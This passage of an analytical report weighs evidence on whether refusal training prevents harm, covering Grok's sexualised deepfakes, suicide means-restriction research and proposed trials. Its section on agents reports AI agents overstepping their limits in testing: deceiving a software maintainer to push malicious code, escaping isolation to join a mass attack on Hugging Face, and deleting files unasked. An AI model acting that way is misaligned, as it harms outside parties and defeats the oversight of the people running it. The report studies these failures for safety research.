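Neither estimate counts victims, because the CCDH's definition includes swimwear and underwear, and some of the pictures may have shown people who had asked for them or who don't exist. The CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in its sample. With so few in the sample, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but the CCDH's definition is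 broad enough to include pictures that a court might not classify that way. Even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that is still 180,000 images in nine days.

Telegram bots and "nudify" apps had offered such pictures for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. A video takes more work than a still, so these figures are not strictly comparable with Grok's. It is unlikely that most of Grok's users had been making pictures at anything like this rate elsewhere and then moved to X, though some may have used private apps before. A great many people evidently started only when they could get such pictures by replying to a post.

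Grok is a serious problem for the claim that refusals are pointless because everything is available somewhere. Hughes and colleagues use it to distinguish harm that requires someone to adapt a model with skill and effort from harm that a public product enables "out of the box". The scarcity of recorded harm from uncensored language models is mostly evidence about the first kind. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Grok's users could just ask, without having to get around any protection.

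### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January X limited the account's image generation to paying users (AI Forensics gives the date as 9 January), and the number of images fell sharply. The share made by verified users rose from 22% to virtually all. On 14 January X said it had also stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of about 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share below 10% by 13–14 January. If Grok had then returned to its December output of about 35,000 images a day, a fall from 53% to 10% would have meant about 15,000 fewer such images each day. The real effect could be smaller, because the craze might have faded without any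 restrictions and users could move to another part of the same product.

The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics found that people could get far more explicit images there, and Euronews (2026) reports that nudity or sexual activity dominated the user-generated content it analysed in mid-January. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of test prompts after X announced its new limits and still obtained sexualised images of people who had not consented. Months later, WIRED found deepfakes of famous women on Grok's service, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

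The restrictions therefore probably did most to reduce the public humiliation of women whose altered photographs appeared under their own posts. They did much less to stop people from making the pictures in private and sharing them some other way.

Official investigations may yet establish which safeguards xAI had. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened one on 12 January, and the European Commission followed later that month. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. In December, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

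The lesson about convenience should carry over to chatbots, but the effect should be smaller for most text. A fake nude of a real woman did harm as soon as Grok posted it, while a phishing email harms nobody until a fraudster sends it and someone falls for it. In the formula for prevented harm, the chance that help leads to harm is therefore close to one for a non-consensual picture posted in public and far lower for most text. Harassment is the nearest equivalent in text, because the teenager whom Narayanan and colleagues imagined using a chatbot to write dozens of bullying messages would only have to send them.

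### Where abusers go instead

Some people look elsewhere when a source of fake sexual images closes. The website Mr. Deepfakes closed in the spring of 2025, around the time the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines a 4chan board where people ask strangers for such images. It compares the number of posts there with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other series chosen to match the board's trend before the event. The board received an average of about 3,294 more posts than the control.

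They conclude that the closure and the vote caused the increase. That is plausible but less certain than it sounds. The board ranked first of ten series, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with ten. 4chan had also been offline for part of April. Forum requests also need volunteers to fulfil them, so the extra posts may not have replaced all the images the closed site would have supplied.

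IWF analysts report that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for people who make child sexual abuse imagery, because these systems run offline with no moderation. Some dark-web forums warn members against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban anyone who tries to use them, because the provider might keep records that identify the user. Monitoring therefore deters these offenders more than refusals do. Stricter refusals on commercial products would hardly affect them while open models serve their purpose.

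The IWF's figures are also evidence that models without safeguards do visible harm. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* links the change to several open-source video generators released that year, which offenders started using immediately. The totals depend partly on where analysts search, and much of the material never leaves private devices or encrypted networks. But the rise in videos is too large to dismiss, and it came soon after capable open tools appeared.

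These offenders often spend months learning complicated methods, whereas the users who produced an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children with Grok in eleven days needed no such skill. The two groups probably overlap very little. The Grok estimate is nearly three times the number of AI-made items the IWF confirmed in all of 2025, although the IWF applies a stricter standard and examines each item.

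Many of the people who use nudification apps are children themselves. IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes circulated through Telegram networks covering more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. A schoolboy who needs an app to make such a picture is much more likely to give up when the app refuses than someone who has spent months building his own system.

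## Has it restrained AI agents that act on their own?

Companies increasingly run language models as agents. An agent works towards a goal by itself, running programs, visiting websites and changing files, sometimes for days. A chatbot does harm through a person who wants help with something bad or trusts a bad answer, but an agent can do harm directly, even during a task that nobody would object to.

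The formula for deliberate misuse starts from the number of harmful requests, so it doesn't fit this case. For agents it becomes

prevented harms = tasks × fall in the share of tasks with a harmful action × chance that the action does harm

When an AI agent acts on its own, there is no refused user who could look for help elsewhere. Training that reliably kept agents within bounds would therefore have prevented nearly all the harm it stopped, except what other safeguards would have caught anyway.

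But developers built refusal training around requests and replies. With an agent, the request may be innocent and the harm may come thousands of steps later, in an action that looks ordinary on its own. Deleting a file is housekeeping or sabotage, depending on whose file it is. Long tasks also give an agent many chances to go wrong. If it has a small chance p of doing something harmful at each of n decisions, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

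1 − (1 − p)^n

A refusal rate that is good enough for a chatbot may be far too low for an agent, which can make many decisions in one task. Giving in to one harmful request in 1,000 would be an excellent record for a chatbot, but an agent that goes wrong in one decision in 1,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a task with 1,000 decisions. The figure is rough because real decisions aren't independent.

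### Do refusals carry over to actions?

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether refusal training restrains agents that control a web browser, using 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused a harmful instruction as chatbots often carried it out as agents. When people reworded the instructions, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one running o1-preview attempted 63. Both models are now out of date, and developers may since have trained newer ones on such tasks.

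In those tests a user still asked for the harm. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked at harm that nobody requests, in models being trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model earns a reward if the program passes its tests. The researchers varied the system prompt. In one version, they mentioned that another team had stored a new model in a certain file, and that the new model's success would make the achievements of a developer called Bob worthless. They then checked whether the program also did damage, such as deleting that file.

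They wrote 108 prompts. A third told the model to take the harmful action, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background. The table shows the average share of training runs with at least one harmful action, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Told to | Given hints | Given background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-L8B | 68.3% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
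| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Meta trained its Llama model to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but that training evidently failed here, even when the prompt spelled out the harmful act. The DeepSeek model comes from the same Llama base model and had much less safety training, yet it did harm in fewer runs. But it also reasons step by step before it answers, and both Qwen models did less harm when they reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training backfired. Reasoning may help a model apply what it has learned about harm, or may just keep it focused on the programming problem.

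The models may have behaved better than the percentages suggest. A run counts as harmful if any answer in it is harmful, so by the formula above, a run of 1,000 independent answers would reach Llama's 74% if only about one answer in 730 did damage. The models are also small and far weaker than the agents that caused trouble in the summer of 2026.

### The British tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents free to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false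 identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent also took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

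AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet because, it explains, the need for such instructions had not been clear with models that had alignment training. In effect, the testers were relying on that training to keep the agents within bounds, and in ten runs it failed to do so. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed that the people they were dealing with were part of a fictional test.

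### Who stayed out of the Hugging Face attack?

The larger incident took place at OpenAI, which in July set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the exercises were scored. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices.

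About 500 agents on the message board, or two in five, did not join the attack. Most of them probably never had the choice, so they are not evidence of restraint. METR looked separately at 533 agents that were active at the time and had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of these joined, so at most 53 stayed out. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined quickly. Most of the remaining 450 or so therefore seem to have finished before the attack or arrived after it.

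METR reports one agent that refused outright on ethical grounds. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before acting, it described the attack as malicious activity it should avoid. There may have been more such refusals, because METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and ethical refusal was not among them. METR gives no breakdown of why the other agents stayed out, and some may just have been busy with something else. Even if all 53 had refused on principle, they would have been a tenth of the agents in a position to join.

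Milder objections were common but rarely changed what the agents did. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, before carrying on. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

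In a few cases, an ethical objection changed what an agent did. One agent had gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk. Another asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. The agent that objected had been the first to find a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, so whatever made it object to manipulating a person evidently didn't stop it from breaking into a company.

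These small restraints are the most promising evidence of prevention in the incident. A defender of the training could fairly say that a helpful-only agent would have had less reason to hold back. But the email would probably have done little harm, and the refusal to join the attack did not protect Hugging Face, because some 700 other agents continued without the one that refused. Substitution is therefore also a problem, in another form, when agents work as a group and share what they find.

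### Why there is nothing to compare

Tests on simulated networks are safer and can be easier to interpret. In September AISI reported on an exercise in which agents could attack targets outside their task by tampering with software that the targets relied on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with filters off, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

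The share of completed attacks depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, so a higher share doesn't by itself show that the newer model is less restrained. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol tried in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those attempts, while Astra tried in 30% and nearly always succeeded. The results would almost exactly match the reported figures, but Sol would be the less restrained model. To judge the training, we would need to know how often each model tried.

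We would also need to test the same models without the training, which none of these exercises did. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its 43 runs at AISI. That result is consistent with a helpful-only version going out of bounds in 80% of runs, which would mean the training kept about 25 runs in bounds, or in the same 21%, which would mean the training did not reduce the rate.

The bad runs therefore show that the training is unreliable, not that it is useless. The 112 runs in which nothing went wrong can't simply be attributed to the training either, because an agent may stay within bounds when it solves the exercise as intended, never thinks of the alternative, or isn't skilled enough to try it. Lack of skill is a serious possibility for the five models at AISI that took no unsanctioned actions, if they were weaker than Mythos 5. Likewise, most of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents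 never appeared on the message board, but many of them may have had no reason to cheat, since the agents that looked for ways to do so were usually those with an impossible exercise.

It is unclear how much ethics-based training the agents at OpenAI had. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model. METR understands that this was not a helpful-only model, but OpenAI removed some details of its training from the report. OpenAI has also withdrawn the model from research use, so METR could not question it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, with its hacking filters switched off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, a company that used both ethics-based training and filters would have got much of its protection from the filters.

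Other kinds of training may have made agents less restrained. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. Developers also reward agents for completing difficult tasks, and persistence helps with that. According to The Decoder, METR called in July for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

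### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). If the model would have caused damage when customers used it, the decision to shelve it prevented harm.

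It is hard to give the training credit for that. Without the training, the model would presumably have done no better in the tests, and OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to hold it back, so the public would have been just as safe. The credit belongs to the testing and to the people who acted on the results even though doing so hurt the company somewhat.

A defender could reasonably argue that training and testing are parts of one process, since developers use failed tests to decide what to train next. If OpenAI retrains the model and later releases a version that stays within its limits, the training will deserve credit for the improvement, but showing this would take evidence from that version's behaviour in use. Training could also make matters worse if it led a model to behave well only when it appeared to be in a test. The model would then pass, and the company would release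 something it would otherwise have kept back.

The amount of harm the decision averted is also uncertain. Customers who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra can still use GPT-6 Astra, which made unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation. The benefit to the public is the difference between the harm the two models would do, with whatever filters OpenAI applies to each. Cancelling a release also doesn't reduce the risks of using a model inside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

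## What evidence would settle the question?

Public health researchers have long faced a form of Roko's problem. When a government makes a poison harder to get, nobody can name the people it saves, and some people who can't get the poison may use another method. Two British examples show how far researchers can answer such a question with national statistics. Later studies of search engines are a closer comparison to chatbots because they look at what people do after a computer blocks their request.

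### The end of coal gas

British homes once cooked with coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. From the late 1950s suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and later they switched to natural gas. In 1963 domestic gas accounted for nearly 2,300 suicides in England and Wales, or 40% of the total. By 1975 hardly anyone died this way. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over those years, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. If nothing else had changed, at most about 12% of the people who would have used gas died by another method instead.

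The timing also suggests that the change in the gas caused the decline. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell along with the carbon monoxide content in every age and sex group. Some people did switch to other methods. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that drug overdoses rose in England and Wales, most clearly among women and younger men.

Other countries had less encouraging results. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. Its rates give these changes in yearly suicides per 100,000 people.

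| Country and years | Domestic gas | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.1 |
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |

The Scottish figures could mean that three-quarters of the people who would have used gas used another method. But in the Netherlands and West Germany, suicides by other methods rose by at least twice as much as gas suicides fell, more than substitution could explain even if everyone had switched. Something else was raising suicides there, and may have done so in Scotland too. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew conclude that a coincidental rise in other methods hid the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands. They may be right, but the national totals fit either explanation.

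Lim and colleagues studied 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, car exhaust and medicines to see whether people switched to other suicide methods. If everyone had switched, each fall in suicides by the restricted method would have come with an equal rise in suicides by other methods, a slope of −1 on their graph. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% range from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental.

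This test is weaker than it looks. Their line predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, which also vary with unemployment, prescribing habits and many other factors. That unrelated variation pulls the slope towards zero. If it were as large as the variation in the restricted method, complete substitution would give a slope of −0.5, not −1. The result is some evidence against complete substitution, but it is consistent with substantial partial substitution.

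### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Average deaths involving the drug in England and Wales fell from 212 a year to 154. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, asked whether the law was responsible. They fitted this equation to the death rates from 1993 to 2004:

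rate = a + b × year + c × (1 after the law, 0 before) + d × (years since the law)

Here c is the sudden change when the law began, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. Morgan and colleagues estimated c at −2.69 deaths per million people, a change very unlikely to be due to chance. But deaths from aspirin and antidepressants followed much the same pattern, so they found little evidence that the law itself had reduced deaths rather than coincided with a general decline in drug poisoning.

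Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that every comparison was flawed. The law also restricted aspirin, so aspirin deaths should have fallen too if it worked. Doctors were moving patients to antidepressants less dangerous in overdose. New cars had catalytic converters, which made exhaust fumes less deadly and reduced suicides by means other than drugs. They also pointed out that failing to find a difference does not prove that the law had no effect. They thought it had probably done some good, though less than people had hoped, partly because shops did not always follow the rules.

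Later evidence hasn't ended the dispute. Over the 11 years after the law, paracetamol suicides in England and Wales were 43% below the earlier level, an estimated 765 fewer deaths. The longer series makes the fall more certain but doesn't provide a better comparison. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports falls of 11% to 31% in hospital admissions in five of six studies, but mixed evidence on deaths. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits did not appear in Scotland. Ireland set lower limits of 24 and 12 tablets, yet overdoses there were about the same size as in the UK, which casts some doubt on the idea that the number of tablets in a pack is what matters.

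Researchers still disagree because the government changed the rules everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Buckley and Gunnell wanted governments to plan the evaluation before introducing such a measure. An AI company creates the same problem when it replaces a model for all its users at once, though it could avoid the problem far more easily than a government can.

### Warnings to people searching for abuse material

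Search engines and pornography sites now show warnings to people who search for child sexual abuse material. Like a good refusal, these warnings withhold what the person wanted and may also offer help.

The clearest experiments used fake websites. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, set up a site that claimed to be for swapping sexual pictures and randomly assigned 528 visitors to three groups. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of under-18s is illegal and 38% of those who saw the warning with an animation. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a similar trial in which 474 young men saw no warning, a warning that stressed deterrence, or a warning that offered help. CrimeSolutions, a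 US Justice Department site that grades crime prevention, rates such warnings "Effective". For ethical reasons, the experimenters could not offer real abuse material. They also could not see whether the men who turned back went to another site.

On Pornhub in the UK, a warning and a simple chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. In 82% of cases the user did not search for child sexual abuse material again in the same session, but there is no comparison figure for sessions without the warning. *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation by the trial's evaluators, says that most sessions contained only one such search, and some of those users would presumably have stopped anyway. The evaluators also report that searches fell during the trial but that the effect weakened over time. IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* counts 1,656 requests for more information about getting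 help, about one for every 1,700 warnings.

Google changed its warning in February 2025. The old version mainly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and linked to confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, used a method called difference-in-differences:

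effect = (change where the warning changed) − (change where it did not)

The researchers analysed about 1.07 million search sessions. The comparison countries were Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no warning. The new message lowered the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (range 2.6 to 5.0). Using only European countries, the researchers estimated a drop of 5.6 points. A further check, which compared languages within the same countries, failed because the two groups were already on different trends before the change.

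News events also distorted the results. When police in Denmark arrested a former politician over abuse material, many people there seem to have made one search about the story and left. In the data they looked like deterred offenders, which made the new warning appear less effective for about two weeks. Google's result, like OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations, compares two versions of a safeguard, so it can't show what the original version achieved.

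Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their logs whether someone gave up or switched from Google to Tor, the software people use to reach the dark web. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) studied people who were already there, testing nine messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. On seven days, the site chose a message at random for each blocked search. People clicked a link to help 12% of the time after a neutral message and about 20% of the time after one about the harm to children. But over the whole 70-day campaign, the researchers detected no fall in the share of searches that set off a warning. Ahmia doesn't track its users, so the researchers could have missed a fall in repeat searches by individuals.

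The Finnish charity Protect Children also surveyed more than 6,000 people who were searching for abuse material (*Preventive Pathways*, 2026). Among those who had seen a warning before, 17% said they had clicked for help, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. All of them were still searching, so the survey missed anybody whom a warning had stopped for good. It may also overstate the effect on the rest, because people can easily say they reflected when they didn't. Still, it shows that researchers can survey large numbers of people about a serious crime if the answers are anonymous.

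### Six studies for AI

Chatbots are easier to run experiments on than gas or painkillers, because a company can give different versions to different people at almost no cost and already keeps records of the conversations. The table lists six studies that would fill gaps in the evidence on ethics-based training.

| Study | Comparison | Data needed | Main bias | Counts for the training | Counts against it |
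|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Random users get a retrained model early or late | Harm to users, from surveys or health records | Many people use several chatbots | Less harm among early users | No difference in a trial big enough to detect one |
| Before and after a model change | Users of rival products | Exact dates of updates, and harm by product | Other events at the same time | Harm falls only where the model changed | Rivals' users show the same fall |
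| Follow-up of refused users | Users who got an answer to the same request | What people did next, on any service | People with most to hide don't take part | Many give up | Nearly all get equal help elsewhere |
| Three-arm uplift trial | Internet only, trained model, helpful-only model | Task results from judges who don't know the arm | Volunteers do harmless versions of the task | Helpful-only users do much better than trained-model users | Both groups do equally well |
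| Case-control study | Offenders and similar people who did not offend | Full chat logs from seized devices | Police rarely meet people who gave up | Offenders got help more often | Both groups got help equally often |
| Register of refused attempts | A helpful-only copy receives the same requests | Standard reports and later outcomes | Companies choose what to report | The copy supplies what the user lacked, and the user stops | The copy's help is useless, or the user finds it elsewhere |

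A staggered release would give the strongest evidence of these options about harm to ordinary users. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot to respond better to people in distress and releases the new version over several weeks, choosing at random who gets it first. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the new model. To attribute that difference to the training, the company must change nothing else in the same release. OpenAI's October 2025 retraining coincided with other new safeguards, so even releasing all the changes to randomly chosen users first would not have isolated the training's effect.

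When a company has already changed its model for everyone, the next best method is to compare the product with its rivals. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have suited this method because it was released and withdrawn on known dates, but it lasted only about four days. At the average world rate, about 490 people among 500 million users would die by suicide in any four days. Even if researchers could count every death, the number would have to rise by around 13% to be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. In a country with a tenth of those users, about 49 would die, and the rise would have to be around 40%. Researchers would learn more from changes that last for months and from outcomes that are more common than death.

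Following up with refused users would measure substitution, meaning how often they got the same help elsewhere, which can change the formula's estimate of prevented harm more than thirtyfold. Asking about 385 randomly chosen refused users would be enough to estimate the share who did this to within five percentage points, if they answered honestly. Honest answers would be hard to get. Volunteers could install software that records their use of every chatbot and search engine, but swindlers are unlikely to sign up. An anonymous survey, like the one Protect Children ran, would reach more swindlers but collect less information about each.

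Researchers could also make the comparison by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A company could run such requests from its logs a hundred times each and pick those the model refuses about half the time. For these requests, chance has already divided the users into two similar groups, those who were refused and those who got an answer. Researchers could then compare how often each group came back with follow-up questions or opened a second account. This method would not cover requests that the model always refuses, which are usually the most dangerous, but it would not require a new experiment on users.

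The existing uplift trials mostly compare people who have a model with people who don't. Adding a group with a helpful-only model would show how much of the uplift the training removes. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the trained model and 10% with the helpful-only one. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, or about 1,300 in total if it included an internet-only group. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 had 153. The task is also hard to design, because it must be safe for volunteers to carry out but resemble something the trained model would refuse to help with. If the task were openly harmless, the trained model would not refuse, and the two models would perform alike. The researchers could also let half of each group use other companies' chatbots, to measure how much those make up for the trained model's refusals.

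Case-control studies suit rare outcomes, because researchers start with people who have already done the harm. Suppose police logs cover 100 people who asked a chatbot for help with a fraud and went on to commit it, and 60 of them got the help. Among 100 similar people who asked and dropped the idea, 30 got it. Then

odds ratio = (60/40) / (30/70) = 3.5

This would suggest that getting help made people more likely to go ahead. But a determined fraudster will keep trying chatbots until one answers, so persistence could produce the same figure even if the help made no difference. Looking only at each person's first request would reduce that problem. Finding the comparison group is harder, because police have little reason to seize the phone of someone who gave up.

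A register of refused requests could be modelled on the system NASA has run since 1976, which lets American pilots report near misses confidentially. A refusal alone shouldn't count as a near miss. For each serious case, the company could privately send the request to a copy of the model trained only to be helpful, have an expert judge the answer, and then delete the answer. It could also check whether its filters would have blocked the answer. The register would then separate requests that only the ethics training stopped from those that a filter would have caught anyway and those that the helpful-only copy couldn't usefully answer. An outside body should choose which refusals to examine, because a company would be tempted to pick the most frightening.

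### How large a trial would have to be

Let p be the yearly risk of some harm and d the proportion by which the new training lowers it. For rare events, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

people in each group = 7.85 × (2 − d) / (d² × p)

The number 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the risk is 10 in 100,000 and falls by 20%, each group would need about 3.5 million people for a year. There would then be about 353 expected events in one group and 283 in the other, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

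| Yearly risk | Fall to detect | People in each group for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 in 100,000 | 20% | 180,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 50% | 470,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 20% | 3.5 million |
| 10 in 100,000 | 5% | 61 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 20% | 3.5 billion |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run any of these trials except the last, which would need most of the people on Earth. But the company would have to release the new model fairly slowly. If late users waited only four weeks for it, the trial would need about 46 million people in each group, instead of 3.5 million, to collect the same number of events. Users who also talk to other chatbots would reduce the measured difference between the groups. If that shrank the fall from 20% to 16%, the trial would need 60% more people.

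The choice of outcome matters even more. Suicide is about as common as the harm in the row for 3.5 million, but that figure is for an update that prevents a fifth of cases. Most suicides have nothing to do with a chatbot, so no update is likely to prevent that many. If it prevented one in 200, the trial would need over six billion people in each group.

A trial limited to people at high risk would be small enough to run. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If their yearly risk of death were 500 in 100,000 and better answers lowered it by 20% (both figures are invented), the trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect the difference. The company would have to assign each person to a model at the first sign of danger,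 before either model replied, because the replies could change how people talk and therefore who shows those signs later.

The calculation assumes that users suffer the harm themselves. Fraud harms other people, who may use a different chatbot or none. Researchers would have to count the harm that each group of users causes, which means tracing crimes back to accounts. Terrorism raises the same problem, since an attacker in one group could kill people in both.

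### Evidence for rare disasters

Researchers can't count outcomes in a trial of biological attacks, so they have to estimate each factor in the formula for prevented harm separately. They can then multiply the results, but it is easy to underestimate the error in the combined estimate.

If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If one factor is instead uncertain by a factor of 100, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 146, and measuring the other three perfectly would only reduce that to 100. Developers have published many refusal rates, which help estimate the factor that was already best known. For weapons, the money would be better spent on finding out how many people seriously try, and what they do when a model refuses.

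Showing that any one factor is zero would prove that refusals prevent no harm, even if the other factors were uncertain, but evidence about a single factor cannot prove that refusals work.

### Who would get the worse model?

Comparing today's chatbots with helpful-only versions among the general public would give the most direct answer, but it would be hard to defend. Anyone who thinks the training protects suicidal teenagers can't reasonably give half of them a chatbot without it. Giving fraudsters a model that helps with fraud would be worse, since their victims would never have agreed to take part.

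These objections have much less force against a staggered release, because it takes away no protection that users already had and no one knows in advance that the new model is better. OpenAI, for example, believed that its sycophantic update was an improvement. Companies also routinely test new versions on some of their users, usually to see which one people prefer, and it would be odd to allow those tests but forbid testing for injuries. A company that gives an unproven model to everyone at once is also experimenting, and the results are hard to interpret. An independent board should still monitor outcomes during the trial and have the power to end it if one group is clearly doing worse.

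Consent is harder. In 2014 Facebook caused an outcry when it published an experiment that had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds without asking them. Asking chatbot users to opt in would avoid that problem, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis can't be expected to read a consent form. One compromise would be to ask everyone when they open an account and let them leave the trial at any time.

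The most useful outcomes are in hospital and death records, so someone would have to link them to chatbot accounts. A health agency could match the records and give researchers only totals for each group, so that the AI company never learned who had been in hospital and the agency never read a conversation. Even so, people who knew about the link might confide less in the chatbot.

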